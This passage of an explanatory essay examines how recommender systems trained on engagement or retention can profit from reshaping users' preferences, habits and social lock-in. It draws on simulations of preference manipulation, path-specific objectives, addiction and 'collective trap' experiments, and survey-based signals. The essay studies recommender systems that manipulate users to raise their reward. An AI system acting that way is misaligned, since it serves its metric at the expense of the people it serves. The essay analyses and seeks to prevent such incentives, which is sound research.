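| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but users ended up choosing items that were worthless by their original tastes. The penalty reversed this. The penalised long-horizon system had the highest sum, as expected, since it was built to maximise that sum. But its engagement was about 30% below that of the unpenalised version, a reduction described in the paper as slight. Its items also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), which suggests that it was partly serving preferences users no longer held.

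A real platform would have to rely on the learned model for both training and evaluation. Under those conditions, the penalised system still scored much higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The model ranked the two systems correctly but badly understated the harm done by the unpenalised one. It estimated that system's sum at 7.17, more than double the true value. It also estimated that the system would earn +1.48 when scored by preferences under the random recommender, but the true figure was −1.83.

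### A random feed is not a neutral baseline

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a user with someone who could access and absorb all content. The random recommender is a practical substitute that at least chooses items without any strategy. Applying their equally weighted sum to Marta the reader shows how much depends on this substitute.

| Baseline | Sum for ten articles | Sum for ten clips |
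|---|---|---|
| Her tastes stay as they are | 30 | 18 |
| Random feed, 5% clips | 28 | 22 |
| Random feed, 50% clips | 22 | 34 |

In the last row, the random feed would probably have turned Marta into a clip fan within two or three steps, so even the baseline preferences favour clips. Ten clips beat ten articles once clips make up more than about 12% of the catalogue. The penalty would then encourage the change it was meant to prevent, just because creators had uploaded a lot of clips.

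Other baselines also have problems. A feed of Marta's subscriptions reflects earlier recommendations, which led her to many of the accounts she follows. A group of users without the app would be more independent, but whatever they did instead would also shape their tastes. Kanwal and Tran argue that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They would limit both the total difference from the baseline and how fast it grows. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because staying close to it would preserve the harm.

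### Removing the incentive instead of the change

A penalty based on initial preferences gives the system an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive to change preferences or preserve them, so that people remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt worked out how to train such a system in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022).

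"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to damage on purpose. A user's preferences are an example. A recommendation can increase later rewards in several ways. A good lesson might make a user trust the app and come back, while a clip might change the user's tastes so that later clips get more reward. A path-specific objective counts the first effect but not the second. To do this, the designer calculates the reward each action would bring if the user's preferences developed as they would under some default.

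If the default is that Marta's tastes don't change, ten clips score 0 and ten articles score 10, because the system gets no credit for turning her into a fan. This matches Initial Reward, but the two methods differ if a friend sends her a clip and she becomes a fan without the app's help. Initial Reward would keep recommending articles, while the path-specific system would switch to clips because it starts each decision from her current tastes. This partly answers Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection to freezing a model of the user's preferences, which is that people also change for their own reasons.

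Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. Three versions with different defaults reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. Supporters of slow signals need something close to this division, which lets a system pursue return visits without benefiting from changes in readers' interests.

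Preferences still drifted somewhat. Readers in the simulation became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating the same topics. Removing the incentive to change preferences protects people only if their preferences are stable, meaning that unintended influence rarely does harm. If a reader valued clips at 1.1, a path-specific system would show her one because she already valued them, and this would still turn her into a fan.

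Another obstacle is that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish how much of an effect comes through each path, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. They also have to decide how to distinguish loyalty from preference. If returning has become a habit that grows with use, as in the models of the previous section, a system that builds loyalty is changing what the person wants.

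### Whose judgement should count?

All these methods need a standard for judging change, and the obvious candidates are Marta's past, present and later selves.

Marta's past self has a claim to judge the system because people make plans that they expect to be tempted to break. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. If the assistant obeys the later request, the earlier one was pointless. The system has also had the least chance to influence her past self. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop their preferences from drifting. But a past self can be ignorant or out of date, and the system may already have influenced Marta's, since she may have used the app for years.

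The reason to judge the system by a user's current preferences is that she is the one living through the experience. If she has genuinely lost interest in articles, it would be odd to keep recommending them because she used to like them. Real-time Reward adds up her satisfaction at every moment, judged by her preferences at that moment, so the system can score higher by making her easier to please. A system can respect what she wants today without gaining anything by changing what she wants tomorrow. Path-specific objectives try to achieve this, which seems the most defensible default for an entertainment feed.

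A person's later self knows more than her earlier one. Someone who has learned to enjoy bicycle repair can compare it with gossip, which she could not do before. Kanwal and Tran therefore test whether the person would endorse how things went at the end of some period. Successful manipulation also passes this test, as the score of 20 for ten clips shows, so they combine it with their limits on influence. The later self's judgment is more reliable if she knows how the change came about and has spent some time away from the feed.

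Some standards don't depend on what a user prefers at any particular time. Kanwal and Tran would forbid a system from increasing the factual errors behind people's preferences. Their ideal measure of a good outcome includes objective aspects of a flourishing life as well as satisfied preferences. When it is unclear what someone wants, they would have the system keep that person's options open. A feed that has made someone ill but content can fail standards like these. But somebody has to set them, and a company that profits from use is a poor choice. This objection is strongest in politics, where Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would be ethical to specify which views people ought to hold. It is weaker against a rule that a feed shouldn't mislead people about medicine.

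Philosophers have also proposed an idealised self who is fully informed, calm and impartial. This is close to what reflective preference means, but Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can reach such a state, so there is no such person to ask. They are somewhat reassured that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which version of the friend to serve.

Friends can often do this because they know what a person hopes to become. A DR-MDP represents how much each version of Marta values each item, but it doesn't explicitly represent her view of the change itself, a limitation Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Two cases can have identical numbers but differ in how the person views the change. Asked beforehand, a gossip reader might be glad to become someone who enjoys repairing bicycles, while a reader of articles might refuse to become someone who enjoys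 only accident clips.

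## When do people keep returning to what they would not endorse?

Even if her tastes never change, a person may keep returning to something she would rather do without, because she fails to keep to her own plans or because her friends stay. She may also stop returning for a good reason, such as having found what she was looking for. The table lists five ways in which retention and reflective preference can differ.

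| Cause | In the log | What users might say | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit and weak self-control | Steady daily use | "I meant to stop an hour ago" | A field experiment with payments and limits |
| Social lock-in | Frequent visits, few departures | "I'd quit if everyone else did" | Students' choices with money at stake |
| Success that ends use | A lost user | "I got the job" | Mostly arithmetic |
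| A better alternative | A lost user | "I have choir on Tuesdays now" | Mostly arithmetic |
| Averages | Overall retention rises | Most are content, a few are worse off | A wide spread in self-control problems |

### Habits that people pay to limit

*Digital Addiction* provides detailed field evidence on self-control. Allcott and colleagues ran the experiment between March and July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The paper defines addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems.

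To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the next three. At that rate, the effect would halve about every four and a half weeks. Agarwal and colleagues' return-visit model would classify an effect that fades this slowly as value to the user.

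Participants knew about the payments three weeks ahead. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would have cut down immediately, to weaken the habit before the payments began. Participants cut down only 12% as much as a rational addict would have, and may not have cut down at all. Yet they correctly forecast that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they knew about the habit but did little or nothing to weaken it in advance.

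To measure self-control, the researchers gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Using it was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

A platform that judged such a tool by time spent would probably reject it. Next-day return might not change, because the limits reset every morning. The experiment measured minutes rather than visits, so it doesn't show how much unwanted use came from opening the apps too often and how much from staying too long.

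Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%. This is more than double the direct effect of the limits, because less use today weakens the habit and so reduces use later. In simplified form, the two figures fit together if each minute removed from daily use eventually removes another 0.54 minutes through habit, and so on:

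22 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …) = 22/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 48

The estimate assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If they removed only some of these problems, the true share would be higher. But the surveys also encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use, and offering the tool alone would probably have had less effect. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and short videos have become much more popular since.

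### Staying because everyone else stays

People with perfect self-control can also keep returning to a product they would not endorse. Suppose Marta's cycling club arranges its rides on a photo-sharing app. She would prefer the club to use email, but if she quits the app on her own, she will miss the rides. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes a product as a trap when someone chooses to use it but would be better off if nobody did.

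Let X be the share of other people who use an app. A person's utility is u(1, X) if she uses it too and u(0, X) if she doesn't. It is zero if the app has no users at all. For a free app, two values matter:

value of staying = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the app's existence = u(1, X)

Marta is trapped if the value of staying is positive but the value of the app's existence is negative. This requires u(0, X) to be negative, which means being left out is worse for her than a world without the app.

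In 2023 the researchers measured these values with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and carried out the choices for some participants so that students had a reason to answer honestly. They then asked about a plan in which all participating students at the same university would deactivate together. The plan would go ahead if two-thirds of the university's students signed up.

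| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need to quit if the researchers ask the other participants to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the app's existence | 60% | 46% |

The difference between the two values is the cost of being left out, which is $79 for TikTok (55 + 24) and $53 for Instagram (47 + 6). The average TikTok user in the study therefore stays because leaving alone would make her worse off, although she would be $24 better off if her fellow students all left with her.

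A company can give people more reason to stay by improving its app or by making it more painful to be without the app, and its retention figures rise either way. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which mark people without an iPhone and can make them feel excluded.

Retention figures also omit people who never joined. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would pay something for other students to quit it, as would 56% of those who did not use Instagram for that platform.

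Students in the experiment may not have believed the collective plan would happen. On average they gave the Instagram plan about a 45% chance, but those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the app's existence. The answers might also reflect a general dislike of technology companies, so the researchers repeated the procedure with map apps, and students put a large positive value on those.

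When asked simply whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. When money was at stake, the figures were 60% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram. Many users are trapped by either measure, but which app traps more of them depends on the method. Users' own explanations fit the trap better for Instagram. Among those who wanted the app gone, 76% of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it, compared with 40% of TikTok users. The results may be weaker for older people who mainly watch strangers' videos, because students on a campus are unusually connected.

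Company documents suggest how social ties can keep people using a platform. A Kentucky school district has sued Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap over the cost of dealing with students' compulsive use of their platforms. *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cites Snap's finding that users add 47% more friends from group chats in back-to-school months. Snap called this surge "a tailwind for engagement for the remainder of the year". New friends could make Snapchat more enjoyable, harder to leave, or both, and sustained use would look the same in each case.

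Time limits on Marta's phone wouldn't free her from this kind of trap, because the club would still arrange its rides on the app. She needs the others to move too. The two problems can also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's excessive use draws in her friends, they may form habits of their own.

### Users who leave because the service worked

A good job site loses users when they find jobs, and a good dating app loses them when they find partners, so retention can be a badly misleading measure of how well these services work. Suppose that each month a job seeker finds a suitable job with probability h and leaves, and that 10% of the rest give up. The share who stay for another month is then 0.9 × (1 − h), which falls as the site gets better at finding people jobs.

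| Chance of finding a job each month | Users kept from month to month | Average months on the site | Users who eventually find a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 6.9 | 34% |
| 20% | 72% | 3.6 | 71% |

Better matching doubles the share of users who succeed, but a system that rewarded return visits would choose the worse matching. It would also choose a slow language course over one that taught people quickly.

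Whether good service brings people back depends on how soon they need it again. Search engine users often have a new question within hours, so poor results can reduce visits within weeks, as they did at Bing. Someone who has found a good job may not need another for three years. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a return after three years counts for less than 0.002% of a return today. Satisfied users may recommend the site to friends, but a reward based on each person's own visits doesn't include that benefit.

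Services with a narrow purpose can partly solve this problem by rewarding the recommender for the outcome itself, such as a job offer or a passed exam. A general video feed has no such event to record when Marta gets her gears working.

### Better things to do elsewhere

People may also leave because their alternatives have improved. Suppose an evening on the app is worth 2 to Marta and an evening with a local choir is worth 5. She gains 3 each time she chooses the choir, but the platform records only her absence. If the app had recommended the choir, a system that learned from return visits would rate that recommendation among its worst.

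The reward depends on whether the app beats the alternative, not on how much she gains when it doesn't. A platform can therefore do well by offering her a better evening or by keeping her from hearing about the choir. It can also make leaving inconvenient. The court allowed the school district to pursue a claim that the platforms made accounts harder to delete than to create. Such barriers keep the number of accounts up, but they increase return visits only if some people who wanted to leave come back.

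It is hard to measure how good life without an app would be, because that depends on what other people do. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked TikTok users how much they would value other social apps if they lost TikTok. Those values rose more if a ban removed TikTok for everyone than if only the user gave it up. An experiment that pays individuals to leave may therefore make life without the app look worse than it would be if their friends left too.

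### Who disappears in the average

The 48 minutes a day that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems are spread very unevenly across participants. In their 2026 account of the experiment, the figure is below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 60 minutes for 32%, including 13% above 100 minutes. The participants above 60 minutes therefore account for roughly half of the excess use, or more.

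Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new ranking makes people open an app on more days each month. For 87% of users the increase is 0.2 days, and they are glad of it. The other 13%, who already struggle to stop, open the app on one extra day. The platform sees an average gain of about 0.3 days and launches the ranking, although over 40% of the gain comes from people it has made worse off. Separate results for heavy and light users would help, but some heavy users are content with their use, so the platform still would not know which users it had harmed.

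Some evidence suggests that compulsive use can also reduce retention. In another case, brought against Meta by the attorneys general of 29 states, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation that called problematic use "a driver of churn", meaning it leads people to leave. In its survey, 56% of teenagers found it difficult to manage their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram.

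This gives a company that cares about retention a reason to reduce compulsive use, which a company that only counts minutes doesn't have. But the reason may be weak. If 5% of other teenagers deleted the app in a given year, 10.5% of affected teenagers would, and almost 90% would stay. More frequent visits from those who stayed could easily make up for the losses. Problematic use also may not have caused the deletions.

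Other documents quoted in the order describe pressure in the opposite direction. One employee worried that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". Another wrote that directives from the top were about "making sure people keep coming back for more". Meta's chief financial officer asked in an email for updates on goals for teenagers, including one of millions of teen users. The states' lawyers selected these documents, and Meta denies that its apps are addictive. The judge ruled only that the dispute should go to trial.

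In August 2026 the states and Meta reached a settlement, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement Forcing Meta to Redesign Instagram* (2026). Meta says the terms, which still need a judge's approval, will limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook by default and require a parent's permission to turn the limit off. The limit would shorten some teenagers' use considerably, but daily retention could stay the same because a teenager who reaches the limit every day still returns every day.

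### Three rewards and the same user

Rewards based on return visits differ in how often they count a compulsive user. Suppose Marta opens an app every half hour from 6 p.m. to 11 p.m. and next opens it at 7 a.m. If she sets a limit that locks her out after the 7 p.m. visit, she loses eight visits, and the gap after her last one grows from 8 hours to 12. Kuaishou's system, which rewards short gaps between sessions, would earn less reward once she set the limit. Next-day return would stay the same, because she comes back in the morning either way. Spotify's measure of item-level habit would also stay the same, provided she still played her usual podcast that day.

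| Situation | Short gaps between sessions | Days spent with one item | Return the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| She checks the app all evening | Rewards every extra visit | Counts each item once a day | Counts her once a day |
| She stays because her friends do | Rewards frequent checking | Rewards it if the friends share the item | Rewards daily presence |
| She gets what she needs and leaves | Penalises the absence | Favours a long series over a short course | Penalises the absence |
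| She finds something better to do | Penalises the absence | Penalises it if she drops the item | Penalises the absence |
| A minority is harmed | Heavy users can dominate the data | People with many listening days count for more | Each user counts at most once a day |

Kuaishou's adjustments reduce the dominance of heavy users, but a faster return still always improves the score. The system also gets an additional reward for watch time, which grows the longer Marta stays.

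Next-day return is safer mainly because it leaves out so much. Marta's eight extra visits don't raise it, but it also counts ten minutes of use the same as three hours. Item-level habit probably comes closest to what people would endorse, since choosing the same podcast week after week seems more deliberate than opening a feed. But Spotify's tests measured listening, not whether people were glad of the habit.

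On average, retention still looks like a better reward than watch time, which gives credit for every unwanted minute. If most of the 48 minutes come from staying too long rather than returning too often, rewarding next-day return instead would remove the direct incentive to produce them. The link between problematic use and deletion also favours retention, although none of these studies compared how well the two rewards match users' considered judgement.

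### How much weight should regret carry?

People endorse many of their habits. About 42% of participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19% thought their phone made their life worse. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing features that people would want more of in the future from features they would choose in advance to restrict. Both kinds can increase time spent.

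They also estimate that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. Estimates of the benefit that users get from a single platform are much larger, ranging from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. But studies of these benefits have generally held other people's use fixed or assumed that it doesn't harm non-users. In the student experiment, a measure of this kind put TikTok's value at $55 per user, yet the same users would have paid $24 for all of them to quit together. If traps like this are common, the benefits could be much smaller than estimated.

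People may also exaggerate their regret to researchers because they know they are supposed to disapprove of screen time. To guard against this, Allcott and colleagues did not mention phones or social media in their recruitment adverts, and they relied on choices with real consequences as well as on opinions. Participants kept their limits for weeks, and the treatments helped most among those who had shown the most interest in cutting down. Social pressure could still have influenced some participants, since the surveys encouraged them to set limits.

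Marta's judgment of her evening may also depend on her mood and the timing: she may condemn it when she is tired at 1 a.m. and shrug it off on Saturday. The time-limit tool offers a way to test her wishes without asking about regret. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it at once, while others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes or could not extend it at all. Temptation should have less effect on a decision about using the app in 20 minutes than on a decision about using it now. If Marta asks for more time and still wants it after the wait, she probably had a better reason than impulse.

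Paying people to use their phones less raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted, but changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues also report a later experiment, published in 2025, in which five more weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

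People may have good reason to regret their use even if it does them little harm. Participants gave up almost an hour a day without becoming measurably less happy, so that hour can't have been adding much to their happiness. Regret also doesn't have to be about happiness. Marta might reasonably wish she had spent her evenings learning the guitar, even if she would have felt no better afterwards.

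## How much do a few direct answers from users add?

Marta's return visits don't show whether she is glad she came back. Asking her would help, but most people never answer a survey or use a control. A platform therefore has to use the answers it gets to interpret everyone else's behaviour. The benefit depends on what the platform asks and how it combines the answers with the behavioural data.

### Choices and ratings mix the same two motives

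In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar and colleagues give every item two values for each user. Enrichment, u, is what the user genuinely wants to get from the item. Temptation, v, is its immediate appeal. (The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues is about how long people stay, whereas this one is about which item they pick.) Faced with several options, the user picks the one with the highest

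choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

If she rates the item afterwards, her rating rises with

feedback score = r × u + (1 − r) × v

Here c and r, which replace the paper's symbols, are weights between 0 and 1. The key assumption is that r is larger than c, because people usually think harder when they rate something than when they pick it. Temptation still affects the rating, so a platform can't treat ratings as pure statements of value. But if it knows both weights, it can compare the two scores and solve for enrichment:

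u = [(1 − r) × (−choice score) + (1 − c) × feedback score] / (r − c)

For a typical user in the paper's simulations, c is about 0.25 and r about 0.75, so enrichment is 1.5 times the feedback score, minus half the choice score. Suppose Marta has these weights and the platform can show her one of three videos.

| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
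| Wheel-building workshop | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Comic repair show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accident clips | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

A ranking based on her choices would put the clips first, and one based on her ratings would put the workshop first.

The formula also shows why thoughtful answers are worth more than hurried ones. An error of 0.1 in Marta's feedback score would shift the estimate of enrichment by 0.75 if she rated videos almost as impulsively as she picked them (r = 0.35), but by only 0.1 if she rated them after proper reflection (r = 1). Errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of answers, so the platform would need about 56 hurried answers to match one thoughtful answer, assuming that the answers are otherwise equally noisy and that the platform knows the choice scores exactly.

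A real platform doesn't know the weights. Anwar and colleagues estimate them together with enrichment and temptation, assuming that a short list of numbers can describe each user and each item. Their evidence that this works comes from simulations.

### When the most enriching video is the wrong one to recommend

One of the paper's authors chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and sent it back unwatched four months later. The author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore want a recommender to maximise consumed enrichment, which is the total enrichment of whatever the user ends up doing, on the platform or off it. For a single recommendation, this is

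expected enrichment = P × u(item) + (1 − P) × u(outside option)

where P is the probability that the item's choice score beats that of the outside option, and u(outside option) is an average.

Suppose the choice score of Marta's outside option varies from evening to evening, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The last two columns compare an evening she would otherwise spend on a gossip site (enrichment 1) with one she would otherwise spend practising the guitar (enrichment 8).

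| Recommendation | Chance she watches it | Expected enrichment, gossip evening | Expected enrichment, guitar evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-building workshop | 11% | 1.95 | 8.21 |
| Comic repair show | 69% | 4.46 | 6.62 |
| Accident clips | 84% | 1.00 | 2.11 |
| Nothing | – | 1.00 | 8.00 |

On the gossip evening, the workshop is the most enriching video but the wrong recommendation, because Marta will almost certainly ignore it and read gossip. The comic show is less enriching, but it is tempting enough that she might watch it instead of reading gossip. On the guitar evening, the workshop is the best recommendation, mainly because she will probably turn it down and practise.

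Which recommendation is better depends on whether the user's outside option is worth more or less than about 5.3. Clicks and return visits don't reveal the outside option's value, so Anwar and colleagues suggest short surveys asking people what they do off the platform. A few answers could matter more than a great many video ratings.

The model also implies that adding an option can do harm. If the platform shows the clips next to the comic show on the gossip evening, Marta will always prefer the clips to the show, and her expected enrichment drops from 4.46 to 1. This applies best to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, and less well to social feeds, where people see most posts without choosing them.

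Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform doesn't have to plan ahead. The best policy is "locally greedy", meaning that each round it recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment for that round alone. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except the user's current outside option, and that nothing carries over between rounds except that nobody consumes the same item twice. It would not apply if watching the comic show tonight made Marta fonder of it or tired of it, as in the models of habit and changing taste.

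In the simulations, 1,000 users chose among recommended items and outside options for 50 rounds. The method gave users more enrichment than rankings based on enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks alone. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings because it kept people away from less enriching options. When the platform's items were more tempting but less enriching, both rankings drew people away from more enriching options. The method still outperformed those rankings when it had to estimate values from past choices and ratings, although it still received the average enrichment of the outside options.

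Another test used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. It doesn't record which films people were recommended and passed over, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those data and treated films outside their sample as outside options. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They fitted their model to the data and simulated users who behaved exactly as it predicted. Their method again did best, but this test couldn't have revealed errors in how the model represents people's choices.

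### Learning from one trusted signal

Another approach starts from a single action whose meaning is fairly clear, such as pressing a button labelled "show me less of this". Anwar and colleagues cite 2021 work by Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt, who used such an action as an "anchor" for inferring what users value from their other behaviour. Few people press the button, but the presses can help a platform interpret the clicks and replies of people who never do.

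In its simplest form, the method needs two assumptions. People press the button only on posts they don't value. And among the posts they don't value, they are equally likely to press it whatever else they did with the post. Suppose people press it on 1% of the posts they don't value, and the platform finds these rates:

| What people did with the post | Share on which they pressed the button | Implied share they didn't value |
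|---|---|---|
| Replied to it | 0.4% | 40% |
| Saved it | 0.05% | 5% |

The platform could then give saves much more weight than replies for all users. Even without the 1% figure, it could tell that people were eight times as likely not to value a post they had replied to as one they had saved.

The second assumption is the most likely to fail, because people who reply a lot may press every kind of button more often. If they pressed this button on 2% of the unvalued posts they replied to, the true share in the first row would be 20%, and the platform would judge replies too harshly.

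An anchor also can't correct an error in the other signals if it has the same error. Marta doesn't press "show me less" while she is laughing at an accident clip, even if on Saturday she regrets how she spent the evening. A platform that used this button as its anchor would learn to avoid what annoys people at the time, but not necessarily what they later wish they had skipped.

Return visits would make a poor anchor, because habit and social ties bring people back too.

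### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta has tried to link direct answers to a slow signal by asking users about that signal. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers. They call this measure Retentive Relevance.

They used AUC to measure how much an answer helped predict whether a person would return the next day. AUC is the probability that the prediction model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to a randomly chosen person who didn't, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

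| Information given to the model | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Plus "How likely are you to return?" | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 0.828 | 0.632 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It helped most with users whose behaviour the platform had the least data on. For them, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

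To rank videos for people who hadn't answered, the researchers trained a simple model to predict p, the probability that a user would give a positive answer about a video. They then adjusted the existing score:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus.
- If p is below 0.38, it gets a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p.
- Otherwise its score stays the same.

They set the upper threshold so that the user would be likely to return for 80% of the videos above it. They aimed for 60% accuracy at the lower threshold, so about 40% of the penalties would be mistakes.

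A 14-day A/B test produced these changes:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The published paper is inconsistent about the units. The heading of its results table labels the results as percentage changes, but the caption and text use percentage points. Percentage changes make more sense, because sessions per user is a count and can't rise by a percentage point. On this reading, someone who opened the app ten times a day would open it one extra time about every 11 months.

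The test used predicted answers, so its results are weak evidence of the value of a user's real answer. Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers had little statistical overlap with any single type of engagement. The answers therefore added information, but they were also hard to predict from engagement data, which the prediction model largely relied on. The model's inputs also included signs of negative feedback, so part of the fall in reports may have come from demoting videos that already looked likely to annoy people, which a platform could do without a survey.

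The October 2025 preprint described the measure as a way to capture "longer term user intentions", but the version published in May 2026 includes the caveat that the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects".

### What the "worth your time" result means

People's forecasts of their own behaviour unsurprisingly help to predict it. Partway through an evening of accident clips, Marta can truthfully answer that she is very likely to return for more, and still wish she weren't. Her answer is direct feedback, but about what she expects to do rather than whether she endorses it. Using it to improve predictions of return makes the slow signal available sooner, but no better as a guide to her welfare.

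The failure of "Was this video worth your time?" has two possible explanations. People may answer carelessly or give nearly every video a good mark, which would make their answers poor evidence of anything. Or their answers may contain information about a video's value that has little to do with whether they return. Suppose half of the videos on a platform are worth watching, and people are equally likely to come back the next day after watching either kind. Their answers would not help predict whether they return, but they would be the only evidence of which half to recommend.

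The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it tested the answers only against whether users returned. A platform that kept only the survey questions that predicted retention could discard the ones most useful for correcting its reliance on retention. To avoid this, it would need to give users' judgements of worth a separate weight in the ranking score and validate them against something other than retention, such as what the same users say a week later.

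The result is weak evidence against the claim that slow signals track what people value. If people mostly came back because their time had been well spent, we might expect their opinions about whether a video was worth their time to help predict whether they return. But the 28 days of past behaviour may already have reflected those opinions, and one video is a small part of anyone's reason for returning.

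Across all content, users' intent to return had a correlation of 0.63 with their judgements of worth. The average correlation was 0.69 for motivational, learning and do-it-yourself videos, but only 0.51 for topics such as celebrities, technology and fashion. The two answers therefore shared about 48% of their variation in the first group and 26% in the second. An intention to return may be a better sign of value for Marta's gear lessons than for celebrity gossip. A platform that could ask only a few survey questions might learn more by asking about topics where the correlation is weaker.

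### Should claims of long-term value depend on what users say?

*Long-Term User Value* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that behaviour alone is never enough. It says predictions of long-term value "must be supported by evidence of explicit, expressed desires", either from individual users or from representative groups of them. It regards settings and controls as the most robust source of this evidence. Where they are missing, it would accept the list of accounts a person follows, survey answers, or predictions based on such answers. It also suggests that small groups of users could study the question in depth, and that outside researchers could check a platform's claims by surveying users about regret.

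The strength of this position is that every method of inferring value from behaviour relies on an assumption about which pattern indicates value. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slower effect on return visits indicates it. If they are wrong, more data on return visits won't reveal the error, but asking users might.

Explicit evidence has serious weaknesses too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute acknowledges that it comes from only a small share of users and that predictions for everyone else can be poor. People follow some accounts because a recommender suggested them, and they may exaggerate their regret. In Anwar and colleagues' model, temptation affects what people say as well as what they do.

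A company could also meet such a standard by choosing a convenient question. Meta's 63,708 answers are explicit and come from many countries, but they concern what people expect to do. If a rule required only "survey evidence", a platform could cite them as proof of long-term value. The institute's wording is stricter because it specifies desires, and a regulator would have to keep the distinction between desires and expectations.

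Many of the objections are about training a recommender on direct answers, and they are weaker if the answers serve only as a check, which doesn't need an answer from everyone. Suppose for illustration that 30% of users regret their last session. By standard formulas, a platform would need about 33,000 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change under a new ranking. That is within reach of a company that collected over 60,000 answers to one question in two months. Detecting a change of a tenth of a point would take about 3.3 million answers per group. Direct answers could therefore support a yearly comparison with a long-running holdout, where differences may have built up, but probably not a decision about each small change.

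Small-group discussions provide even fewer answers, but they come closest to measuring reflective preference because participants have had time to think. They are better suited to broad questions, such as how much a feed should favor learning over amusement, than to questions about what Marta should see tonight.

### Requests in users' own words

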